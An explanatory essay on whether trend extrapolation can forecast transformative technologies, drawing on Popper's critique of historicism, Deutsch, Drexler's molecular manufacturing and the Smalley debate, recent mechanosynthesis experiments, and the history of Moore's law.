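# Can trends forecast transformative technologies if the future is unpredictable?

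## What is unpredictable and what a trend can still show

Technology forecasting means estimating what machines and methods will exist in the future, what they will cost and how well they will work. Governments, companies and researchers rely on it to decide what to build, what to fund and what to guard against. The highest-stakes forecasts concern transformative technologies, those that change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual candidate today.

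People in this field often claim both that nobody can predict the future accurately and that forecasters can extend a measured technology trend, such as a falling price, into the future. These claims seem to conflict. Extending a trend to 2040 is a way of predicting something about 2040, and if nobody can know what 2040 will be like, it is hard to see how the prediction is useful.

Some of the conflict comes from loose wording. A *prediction* is a claim that a particular event will happen, usually by a stated time, such as that a company will sell a fusion reactor by 2040. A *projection* is a claim about what follows if stated conditions hold. For example, if a price keeps falling by a tenth each year, it will halve in a little under seven years. That projection stays correct even if the price stops falling next year, because it only describes what happens if the fall continues. *Trend extrapolation*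 produces a projection by extending a measured past rate of change into the future. To turn that projection into a prediction, the forecaster has to assume that the rate will continue. Most of the difficulty comes from that assumption, and it grows with the *lead time*, the number of years ahead the forecast reaches.

### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting history. He used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should aim to predict the course of history, and can do so by finding its underlying laws or trends. His main example was Marxism.

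Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, quotes the argument from Popper's preface. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that does for society what theoretical physics does for matter.
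5. So historicism has the wrong aim, and it collapses.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example. To illustrate the inference that history is therefore unpredictable, the paper cites Thomas Malthus, the English economist who expected population growth and finite resources to end in mass starvation. Malthus used the best knowledge of his day, but he could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

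The remaining premise is that future knowledge is unpredictable, which Popper called the decisive step. His short defence is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". To predict a discovery in full, a forecaster would have to state it, and anyone who can state it has already made it. Popper also published what he claimed was a formal proof in *The Open Universe*, and credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, the idea is that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A society contains its own scientists, so it is a predictor of this kind and cannot work out its own future knowledge.

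Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge might affect it, a limit that matters a good deal for technology. He allowed that economists and others can test theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. McDonough takes this to mean that an economist who knows the state of an economy in detail might forecast the effect of a particular tax cut over the next year or so, but should have no such confidence about the next fifty years.

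### Laws and trends

Popper's second argument applies more directly to people who extrapolate trends. Historicists liked to ask why sociologists can't predict a revolution if astronomers can predict an eclipse, and the argument starts from that question.

Popper's answer was that an eclipse forecast combines two statements. The first is a conditional prediction that follows from a scientific law, that if bodies with certain masses are in certain positions, they will move in a certain way. The second is that the sun, earth and moon meet those conditions. Together they give an unconditional forecast with a date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Popper thought this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. The solar system is close enough to all three, but human society is none of them.

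A law, in Popper's sense, holds everywhere and always, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history, such as a rise in some quantity in one place between two dates. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Popper accepted that trends exist and that it can be useful to notice them. But he objected that a trend itself needs explaining, so it cannot support a forecast in the way that a law supports the forecast of an eclipse. He thought the historicist's central mistake was to believe in "absolute trends", which continue regardless of conditions, and he blamed this on a failure to imagine the circumstances in which a favourite trend would stop.

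The projection "if the trend continues, the price will halve" is safe only because it adds almost nothing to the trend beyond arithmetic. A projection becomes informative when it depends on conditions other than the trend itself, such as manufacturers continuing to expand output and no raw material running short, because people can check those conditions.

A lasting change in the rate or direction of a trend is a *trend break*. Some breaks come from outside, as when a war closes the factories. Others come from the growth process. Many growing quantities follow an *S-curve*, or sigmoid: growth starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off, as when a new product spreads until almost everyone who wants one has one. The standard mathematical version is the logistic curve, in which a quantity $y$ with a ceiling $K$ grows at the proportional rate

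$$r\left(1 - \frac{y}{K}\right).$$

When $y$ is tiny compared with the ceiling $K$, the growth rate is approximately $r$, the rate of a plain exponential. When $y$ reaches a tenth of $K$, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in noisy data. So a forecaster with early data usually can't tell whether the curve will level off, let alone when.

### Whether the argument reaches rates and totals

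The published objections to Popper focus on his premise about future knowledge. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that this premise is true only by definition, because Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now. The article compares him with a professor who tells his class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because it is impossible to know the answers one doesn't know. The professor's statement is a tautology and doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions.

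This objection seems logically right, but it barely weakens Popper's argument. He needs only the further assumption that people will keep discovering things, which Mises Wire would also expect. Its other objection is stronger. Even if nobody can know all the important developments to come, somebody might still know a few of them.

Television is a fairly clear example of a technology whose function was predicted before its mechanism was known. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted it without understanding how to make a television set. Mises Wire mentions this line of reply but sets it aside in favour of the logical objection, although the reply is more useful to a technology forecaster. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) cites a similar approach in a 1975 essay by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger, who defend social prediction by considering the type of future knowledge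 at issue.

A forecaster can predict a number without predicting the discoveries behind it, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Suppose a product's cost falls each year because hundreds of engineers find small improvements. Nobody can describe the improvement that will cut the cost in 2035, since anyone who could would make it now. But a forecast that the cost will fall by about a tenth in 2035 doesn't describe the improvement, so it avoids the contradiction Popper found in predicting a discovery. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, reasons this way when he compares technology to a gas, whose pressure is predictable although its molecules are not. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed molecular manufacturing, responds differently to the argument that discoveries are unpredictable. He leaves future discoveries out and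 asks what known physical law allows.

So the strictly logical part of Popper's case does not rule out forecasting a rate of discovery or an aggregate such as cost. Such forecasts are possible without contradiction, but they may still be inaccurate. The point about trends still applies, because a rate of improvement also depends on conditions: enough people and money, a supply of problems about as hard as the ones already solved, and some distance left before a physical limit. An aggregate is also unaffected by the details only while no single detail is big enough to move it, and sometimes the content of one discovery changes the rate. A new scientific instrument can speed up work in every laboratory that buys it, and a rival product can abruptly end investment in the old one.

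Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a related objection based on climate science. Masrani, who opposes longtermism (the view that improving the very long-run future is an overriding moral priority), summarises the objection and answers it. Daniel argued that climatologists look ahead to 2100 even though people will learn a great deal that bears on the climate before then, and nobody concludes that planning for climate change is pointless. Forecasting advanced AI may be harder, he said, but it is the same kind of problem, and forecasters can use laws and trends in both cases. Masrani replies that the problems do differ in kind, because climate forecasts use physical laws, such as the greenhouse effect, which don't stop holding, whereas AI forecasts use trends, which do stop.

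Masrani and Daniel are each partly right. The physics that turns carbon dioxide into warming is as lawlike as Masrani says. But the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in 2100 depends on what people build and burn, which depends on what they invent. Climate scientists have to use scenarios and trends for that part of a forecast, and they state them as conditions. A climate forecast is therefore a projection in the sense above, because it applies a strong law to uncertain inputs. A technology forecast usually lacks such a law. Daniel's comparison shows that forecasts can be useful even when they depend on future knowledge, but it doesn't show that AI forecasts are as well supported as climate forecasts.

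Masrani also claims less than his title suggests. He accepts that people may extrapolate trends, though not arbitrarily far, and he applies Popper's proof only to long-range forecasts for the whole human species. Elsewhere he goes further and calls "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Popper's argument doesn't support this dismissal. If nobody can foresee what researchers will learn, then nobody can foresee that they will fail to learn how to build AGI, so the argument counts against a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes".

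### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and follower of Popper, accepts that future knowledge is unpredictable but thinks people can still make legitimate predictions, which he contrasts with prophecy. Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes prediction as reasoning from present knowledge, and prophecy as the result of failing to imagine future knowledge.

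In an interview with Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch used the orbit of Mars to explain which forecasts are legitimate. Astronomers can say where Mars will be in a thousand years, provided that nothing intervenes. People might intervene if they learned how to move a planet and found a reason to. The forecast is still legitimate because there is a good explanation of why human knowledge would have to change human life enormously before it affected Mars. By a good explanation, Deutsch means one that is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for. It remains a conjecture, supported only by the failure of its rivals under criticism. The atmosphere is the opposite case because, according to the best available explanations, human knowledge is already changing it and will change it more in future.

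By this standard, a trend line can count as a prediction only if it comes with a good explanation of what keeps the trend going. That seems reasonable, but Deutsch's own examples show that the standard is hard to apply. He praises a book that asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984 and answered that it would collapse at about that time. Deutsch says the author argued from explanations and was only five years off, though the union formally dissolved in 1991. The book gave a rough date for a large historical development, which is close to what Popper said nobody could forecast. In the same interview, Walker asked about a passage in which Deutsch had written that people would achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had claimed it would happen within some number of years, that was prophecy and he should not have written it, but he could defend the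 claim that no known law of biology forbids immortality.

The sharper disagreement is about probabilities. A *distributional forecast* gives a probability to each range of outcomes instead of predicting one number. For a price, it might give a 10% chance of ending below \$5, an 80% chance of ending between \$5 and \$20, and a 10% chance of ending higher. Many forecasters see this as the honest response to uncertainty. Deutsch accepts probabilities only where an explanation supplies them. He accepts a probability that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the earth, because astronomers can calculate it, but rejects any such figure for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant region of comets. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

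A forecaster can reply that the ranges can be checked. If someone issues a hundred forecasts with 80% ranges and about eighty of the outcomes land inside, there is some reason to trust the ranges. Deutsch would call this induction, an inference from past success to future success, and like Popper he thinks induction is a mistake. In practice, both sides want to know why a trend has lasted, but they disagree when the explanation is only partial, as it is for most technologies. Deutsch would then decline to give a number, while a planner with a deadline will use one anyway, and may do better with a number whose past errors somebody has measured.

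### "Laws" of progress

Popper's critics have asked whether anyone ever held the view he attacked. *Historical Laws*, a review in *Partisan Review*, complains that it is often unclear whom Popper was arguing against or which theory he had in mind. Several later writers think his description fits futurists rather well.

Perone, in a blog post on AI forecasts, applies Popper's criticism of historicism to Kurzweil, who expects exponential laws to carry machines past human abilities. Perone thinks such futures are worth imagining but objects to the scientific status that futurists claim for them. Someone who predicts humanity's future from a supposed law of development is doing what Popper's historicists did. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, similarly questions whether any "Law of Increasing Technological Complexity" can be tested, because history runs only once and believers tend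 to interpret new evidence through the law they are supposed to be testing. The blogger ayjay recommends Popper's five steps as a response to technological determinism in general.

The charge applies to anyone who treats an exponential as something that must continue, but not to someone who reports a past rate, names the conditions behind it and gives a range of error, even if both draw the same line on the same graph. Popper noticed how easily people move from one approach to the other. In a passage that Perone quotes, he remarks that prophets run little risk of being exposed, because they can always retreat to less sweeping predictions.

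Anders Sandberg, who studies long-range futures, addressed this question in a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society on 25 January 2021. In the abstract of Sandberg (2021), *Popper vs macrohistory*, he proposes to sort the possible forms of prediction from the impossible ones, to discuss where Popper's critique "overshoots its goal", and to ask in what sense people can study long-range futures in a falsifiable way. By Popper's own test, falsifiability, a claim is scientific only if some observation could prove it wrong. A dated forecast with a stated range passes in the ordinary sense that it can turn out wrong. The claim that "technology will keep accelerating" gives no measure or date, so almost no observation could count against it.

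### Four sources of unpredictability

Popper's five steps concern new knowledge. At least three other things make the future hard to predict, and they weaken trend forecasts in different ways.

Deutsch uses energy as an example of how new knowledge is unpredictable. A forecaster in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and nobody knew it could be a source of energy. Deutsch then supposes that the forecaster had somehow known about nuclear power. The forecaster might have concluded that fossil fuels would fade by mid-century and that carbon dioxide would not build up. Knowing that one fact about the future would still have led to a wrong forecast, because nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that stigmatised nuclear energy.

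If you toss a fair coin 100 times, the gap between heads and tails is typically about 10. After 10,000 tosses it is about 100. The gap grows because the small effects of each toss add up and nothing corrects them. Meanwhile, the share of heads gets closer to a half. Whether accumulated chance makes the future more or less predictable therefore depends on whether the forecaster needs the gap or the share.

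A technology's price may fall by a steady average step plus a random shock each year. If the shocks are independent, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of years, while the steady decline grows with the number of years itself. Over 25 years, the shocks typically add up to about five times one year's shock, and the steady decline to 25 times one year's step. Forecasters looking further ahead can therefore be more confident that the price will be lower, even though they are less sure of the exact price. This assumes that the average step stays the same, which past shocks alone cannot guarantee.

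Weather is so sensitive to small causes that two states of the atmosphere can differ by less than any instrument can measure and still lead to quite different weather a few weeks later. More effort and better computers extend forecasts only a little. Yet July in Paris is reliably warmer than January. Averages can stay predictable as long as small causes only change individual events within a stable pattern. If a small cause moves the whole system onto a different path, the average changes too.

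People's reactions to a forecast can affect whether it comes true. McDonough's example is Marx, who showed capitalists what to fix by publishing his account of capitalism's internal faults. Those who preferred to avoid a revolution could then change their practices, which made the revolution he forecast less likely. Reactions can also sustain a trend. If every manufacturer expects its rivals to cut costs by a tenth a year, each will plan to do the same, and the shared expectation helps keep the trend going. Such a trend can look like a law for a long time and then stop when people no longer believe in it.

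Accumulated chance is the easiest of these to handle, because past ups and downs give some measure of future ones. New knowledge is the hardest, because it can end a trend or rescue it, and the earlier record doesn't show which will happen.

### When a trend forecast is worth having

A trend forecast can be useful even when the details are unknowable, but only if the quantity combines many contributions, so that any one of them can fail or arrive late without much effect on the total. The quantity must also have been measured in the same way for long enough to show how much it normally varies. Five data points can fit a straight line and the start of an S-curve equally well.

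The conditions behind the trend have to last for the whole lead time. Popper's remark about imagination suggests a decent working test, which is whether a forecaster can list what would stop the trend and has checked how close each of those things is. This gives the forecaster information that the trend line alone doesn't provide. A forecaster who can't think of anything that would stop the trend probably hasn't understood why it is happening.

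A trend forecast can guide a decision only if its likely error is small compared with the difference that would change the decision. Suppose a company wants to design a product around a component that must cost less than \$10 in five years. If the forecast range is \$2 to \$6, the company can go ahead without knowing the exact price or which inventions will bring it down. If the range is \$4 to \$40, the company can't tell whether the component will be cheap enough, even though the trend line may look just as smooth.

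The quantity on the graph also has to be connected to what people care about, and this is where forecasts of transformative technology are most vulnerable. A technology is transformative because of its effect on society, and nobody has a long series of measurements of that effect. Forecasters extend something they can measure, such as a price, a speed or a test score, and then argue that society will change when it reaches some level. That argument needs its own evidence, because a steady trend in the measured quantity doesn't show that the quantity is linked to social change.

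## Molecular manufacturing: forecasting what is possible without a date

K. Eric Drexler tried to forecast a transformative technology without a trend line. He used the term *molecular manufacturing* for moving reactive molecules into chosen positions to control where a product's atoms go, and called the machine that would do this an *assembler*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what Drexler expected to follow: pollution-free production of almost anything, near-immortality, colonies across the solar system, and self-copying machines that could threaten life on earth. When Drexler published these ideas in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, nobody had built an assembler, so there was no price or speed to plot.

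Chapter 3 of *Engines of Creation*, "Predicting and Projecting", explains why Drexler thought he could forecast anything about molecular manufacturing. In the letter that opens the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he still describes his subject as the consequences of physics and broad principles rather than the technologies and trends of the day.

### Science, engineering and Leonardo

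Drexler starts by agreeing with Popper that nobody can predict the content of new science. He doesn't try to predict dates or costs either. Engineers knew that the space shuttle was possible, but their forecasts missed its first launch by years and its cost by billions of dollars. In the book's foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky cites the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's similar point that nobody can predict technical details more than about fifty years ahead, because anyone who could foresee them that clearly could probably build the technology much sooner.

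Drexler distinguishes science from engineering. A scientist wants to learn something unknown, while an engineer wants to make something work and can describe a machine in some detail before anyone has the tools to build it. Drexler's example is Voyager, the spacecraft that photographed Saturn. Scientists calculated how sharp its pictures of the rings would be while the cameras were still drawings, because they understood the optics. They couldn't say what the pictures would show, and the rings surprised them.

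New physics could overturn a calculation like this, but a design that stays within well-tested physics is fairly safe from later discoveries. A new theory has to agree with the old one wherever the old one passed its tests. Engineers kept using Newton's theory of gravity to design bridges after Einstein's replaced it, because the two give practically the same answer at that scale.

Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci to show where this kind of foresight works. Leonardo drew machines made of familiar mechanical parts such as gears and bearings, and many of these designs were sound because he understood how such parts act on each other. He also drew flying machines, which would not have flown. The science of aerodynamics did not exist yet, so he could not calculate lift or find out what was wrong with his drawings. A forecaster therefore has to ask which sciences a design depends on and whether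 they exist yet. Drexler thought that chemistry and physics already covered molecular machines well enough. Much of the later dispute is about whether existing science is enough to judge if an assembler would work.

### A limit and a direction, but no rate

Drexler asks three questions about any future technology: what is possible, what is achievable and what is desirable. Physical law determines what is possible, so the answer doesn't change over time. What is achievable depends on where people start and on competition between companies, armies and states. He thinks an advance that could bring better lives or more military power is almost impossible to stop, so competition will push technology towards its physical limits. People can then try to choose a desirable future from those that are still achievable.

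So he projects a limit and a direction of travel. The S-curve formula from the previous section shows how much this leaves out. That formula has a ceiling $K$ and an early growth rate $r$. A trend extrapolator measures $r$ and usually doesn't know $K$. Drexler estimates $K$, or at least a level that $K$ must exceed, and doesn't know $r$. If a capability now stands at $y_0$ and follows the S-curve, the time it takes to reach half the ceiling is

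$$t = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{K - y_0}{y_0}\right).$$

Suppose physics allows a millionfold improvement. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing it by the early growth rate gives a wait of 46 years at 30% a year, or 460 years at 3%. Knowing the ceiling exactly wouldn't help anyone choose between these estimates. Even a large mistake about the ceiling matters less than a mistake about the rate, because the wait grows only with the logarithm of the ceiling.

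Drexler calls his way of estimating the ceiling *exploratory engineering*. The engineer designs a system using only known physics and components whose behaviour can be calculated, even though nobody can make those components yet. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes his main example. Early in the twentieth century nobody could build a large aerospace vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

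A successful design of this kind shows that at least one way exists, though people may eventually choose another. Drexler himself changed the design. In 1986 he imagined tiny assemblers that made copies of themselves. By 1992, in his technical book *Nanosystems*, he had replaced them with desktop factories whose machinery stays fixed in place, and in his 2006 letter he called the earlier approach needlessly complex and inefficient.

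The claim about competition is the weaker part of Drexler's argument, and the same letter gives evidence against it. He complains that molecular manufacturing was a taboo subject in the United States for a decade, and that the founders of the government's nanotechnology programme took care to spend nothing on it. If competition made such advances almost unstoppable, it's odd that the leading military power could ignore this one for so long. He also notes that cars, aircraft and houses had changed only moderately in fifty years, and that revolutionary advances in space had yet to happen because they required better ways to make spacecraft. He could answer that a few decades is a short time, but because his argument gives no rate of progress, he could say the same after any delay.

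### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a Nobel laureate, was the best-known critic of assemblers. He told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him to work in nanotechnology. Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange of letters between them in December 2003, with an introduction by Baum.

Smalley had argued that an assembler would need fingers to control each atom in a reaction. These fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so the machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position, as enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do.

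Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry this would be. Enzymes work in water, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Without water, he thought, Drexler needed a vast area of chemistry that had eluded people for centuries. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices would replace solvents and random motion, and that keeping molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected each device to perform millions of operations a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably must form "a very, very short list".

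Drexler seems to have won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a device that Drexler hadn't proposed. The question about the list was harder to answer on paper. The New Atlantis (2004) observed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version, but the same is true of many things that nobody has tried to build. According to Drexler's letter, a National Research Council committee reviewed the designs in 2006 and found that error rates, speeds and efficiency "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". The committee asked for experiments. Drexler presents the report as a return to realism, but it is also a fairly direct criticism of exploratory engineering, which needs calculations that deserve confidence before anyone runs the experiment.

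### Dates that people attached anyway

Drexler did sometimes give dates. In 1992 he told a US Senate subcommittee that fifteen years would not be surprising for large-scale applications. In 1995 *Wired* asked several researchers when various milestones would arrive, and he gave 2015 for a molecular assembler. Nobody had built one by then, so that forecast was wrong. Large-scale applications had not appeared by 2007, or by 2026, but the 1992 forecast is harder to score because "would not be surprising" could mean a chance of 20% or of 70%.

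Drexler's supporters were more willing to give dates. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease. In his endorsement of the 2006 edition of Drexler's book, he expected the idea to be fully realised over "the next couple of decades". Those decades are now almost over, and no one can make a household object by molecular assembly.

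By 2006 Drexler was more careful and wrote only that such abilities might arrive sooner than most people would expect. He based this on a trend. Microelectronics and DNA technology had improved their basic capabilities more than a billionfold in fifty years, and he thought the developments leading to molecular manufacturing would share this dynamism. He took the rate of progress from other technologies because he could not derive one from physical law. His argument from physical law does not show that this rate applies to molecular manufacturing.

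The economist Robin Hanson centred his criticism on this in *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias. Hanson admires *Nanosystems* and agrees that physical law allows the full capability. But he points out that Drexler's conclusions are compatible with technology growing at its current rate for another few centuries before it reaches the limits, or slowing to a tenth of that rate and growing for millennia. He finds no argument in Drexler for a sudden arrival, except that a finished nanofactory could do things quickly. He says jet planes also circle the world fast, but that hardly meant the first country with any industry could conquer it.

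Hanson then guesses that the field had come 10–30% of the way in the 27 years since *Engines*, with no noticeable acceleration, which suggests one to three centuries still to go. Steady progress at those rates would leave about 63 to 243 years, so the near end of his range should be closer. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined the distance. "Ten per cent of the way" to a nanofactory could refer to the number of reactions that work, the size of the products or the money spent, and each would give a different date. Hanson is extrapolating a trend from a guess instead of measurements, but his estimate was a better guide to the following decade than Drexler's date of 2015. One reader replied to Hanson that machine intelligence might speed the work up, which would make the date of one uncertain technology depend on the date of another.

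### What laboratories could do by 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has begun to test the chemistry that Smalley doubted, using a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface and measures a tiny electric current between them, but the user rarely knows exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by scattering tall molecules over a flat silicon sample and holding a flat-ended silicon probe above them. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip that images the probe and can also react with it. In their first demonstration, the molecules pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe.

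Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the method to add atoms. (*Mechanosynthesis* means making chemical bonds by moving the ingredients mechanically.) Their tool is a cage-shaped molecule on three legs, which carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The process goes roughly like this:

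1. The operators remove two hydrogen atoms from the probe, which leaves a reactive site.
2. They use a voltage to knock the iodine off the tool, some distance away from the site.
3. They line up the tool with the site, set the voltage to zero and bring the two together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt.
4. The carbon bonds to the silicon. As the probe pulls away, the bond between the carbon pair and the tool breaks, and the pair stays on the probe.
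5. They move to a fresh molecule and use it to inspect the result.

The team repeated this to draw an X from nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. They also added pairs to existing ones to make four-atom chains. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried similar operations on bare silicon, with less control over where the carbon settled.

| Operation | Surface | Successes | Source |
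|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated silicon | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | Prepared site on coated silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | Same | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the first pair to four atoms | Same | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the second pair to four atoms | Same | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
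| Donate a carbon pair | Bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | Bare silicon | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

These results count against Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs something like an enzyme in a liquid. The reactions happen in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and on prepared sites they usually give the intended product. The results on bare silicon look more like what he warned about, since the tool often removed a silicon atom when the operators wanted it to leave carbon behind. Blue and colleagues then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs, and the new tool removed silicon every time. Drexler had told Smalley that a chemist who gets the wrong product should change the conditions, and that worked here. But the reliable reactions are still limited to a few operations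 with hydrogen, carbon and silicon.

Current techniques are far from what a factory would need. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and nobody repairs mistakes, a sequence of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. The four carbon steps in the table together succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% a step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. An even chance of completing a million steps would require fewer than one failure per million. Repairs would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues picked up some stray silicon atoms. But each tool molecule delivers its carbon only once, and the operators check the surface after every approach. Drexler's proposed 10-kilogram factory would make its own weight in products within hours, and 10 kilograms of carbon contains about $5 \times 10^{26}$ atoms.

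All three papers come from one company, and their co-authors include Ralph Merkle, whose calculations Drexler cited against Smalley in 2003, so independent replication would be very valuable. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) described the carbon work as a pre-publication study that had not yet reached molecular assemblers.

### Acting on a possibility with no date

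Even if Drexler is right about the physics, it isn't obvious what anyone should do about it. He replies that people who know what is possible can work out what to prepare for. In his open letter to Smalley, he compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. In chapter 3, he worries most about the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous one arrives before the means of containing it, people may not get a second chance, so he thinks they should try to speed up some developments and slow down others.

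Knowing that a technology is physically possible is a good reason to think about it early. It is less help in deciding what to speed up, because the order in which technologies arrive, like their dates, depends on how fast each one progresses. If two technologies are both possible, we can't tell from physical law alone which will come first unless one needs the other.

The rocket example shows which preparations an undated claim can justify. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, and the first person reached space in 1961. A government that believed him in 1903 would have been right to fund some experiments and monitor progress in engines and fuels. If it had started training astronauts, the first recruits would have retired long before anyone flew. An argument that a technology is possible is enough to justify cheap measures that are useful whenever it arrives, but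 expensive measures that lose their value if taken decades early also need some evidence about timing. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book about machines that copy themselves, warns readers not to assume that a goal is near because they can see it.

Evidence about the timing of molecular manufacturing would have to come from measurements repeated for years: how many reactions work, how often each fails, how many steps a machine can complete in a row and how long each step takes. The Ottawa papers supply first values for some of these, but they appeared within about six months of each other and tested different operations, so nobody can fit a growth rate to their results yet.

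## Computer chips and the dates drawn from them for machine intelligence

Drexler could estimate a ceiling for molecular machines but had no growth rate. Forecasters who start from computer chips have more than sixty years of growth measurements, but nobody knows how much computing power a machine needs to match human intelligence. People call the growth trend *Moore's law*, after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel.

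### What Moore counted

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mostly tiny switches called transistors. Adding components makes each one cheaper, because they share the silicon and the packaging. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect that ruins it, which raises the cost. So in any year, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put that number at 50 and reported that it had roughly doubled every year. He expected the doubling to continue for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

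According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. That is little evidence for a thousandfold increase in components per chip, but Moore had also checked some of the conditions his forecast depended on. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch with the precision manufacturers already had, and he saw no physical barrier to making nearly every chip work. The forecast was about right. *Moore on Moore* quotes him as later saying he had only been trying to get across that the technology had a future.

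Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth into its causes. The number of components on a chip had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, or 16 doublings in 16 years. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from designers wasting less of the chip's surface, which he called cleverness. He thought this source of growth had almost run out, because a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, already packed components nearly as tightly as possible. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by 1980. His numbers support this, because larger chips and finer lines alone had supplied a little over nine of the 16 doublings, or one every 1.7 years.

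This kind of trend forecasting is compatible with Popper's criticism, because Moore named the conditions behind the trend and noticed that one of them was about to fail. But he was partly wrong about how it would fail. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, explains that charge-coupled memories did not succeed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The gains from cleverness stopped almost at once instead of tapering off, so chips of the late 1970s had fewer components than Moore had predicted, although his new doubling time was correct.

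Mollick also shows that "Moore's law" has referred to several different measures. It first described the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, then the number on the most complex chips, then the density of memory chips, and later the transistor count or speed of processors. Moore's 1975 graph had no points for 1965 to 1968, because he left out chips that fell well short of what manufacturers could make. Mollick thinks the line would have looked much less regular with them. Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two popular articles in 1977 without explaining the selection, and many readers took it for an unbroken record.

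The doubling time varies as well. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that density doubled about every 26 months. Popular articles often give 18 months, but nobody he asked could trace that number to its source. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future* attributes the 18-month figure to the 1965 paper, in which Moore gave a doubling time of one year. Over a decade, doubling every 12 months gives a thousandfold increase, every 18 months a hundredfold, and every 24 months 32-fold.

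### Inventions that nobody had to foresee

Moore could not have listed the inventions that would keep his trend going. The microprocessor and the dynamic memory chip, the two products that later drove the industry, did not exist in 1965. Over the next decade or so, companies tried at least eleven families of circuit design, and nearly all of them turned out to have a flaw that ruled them out for complex chips.

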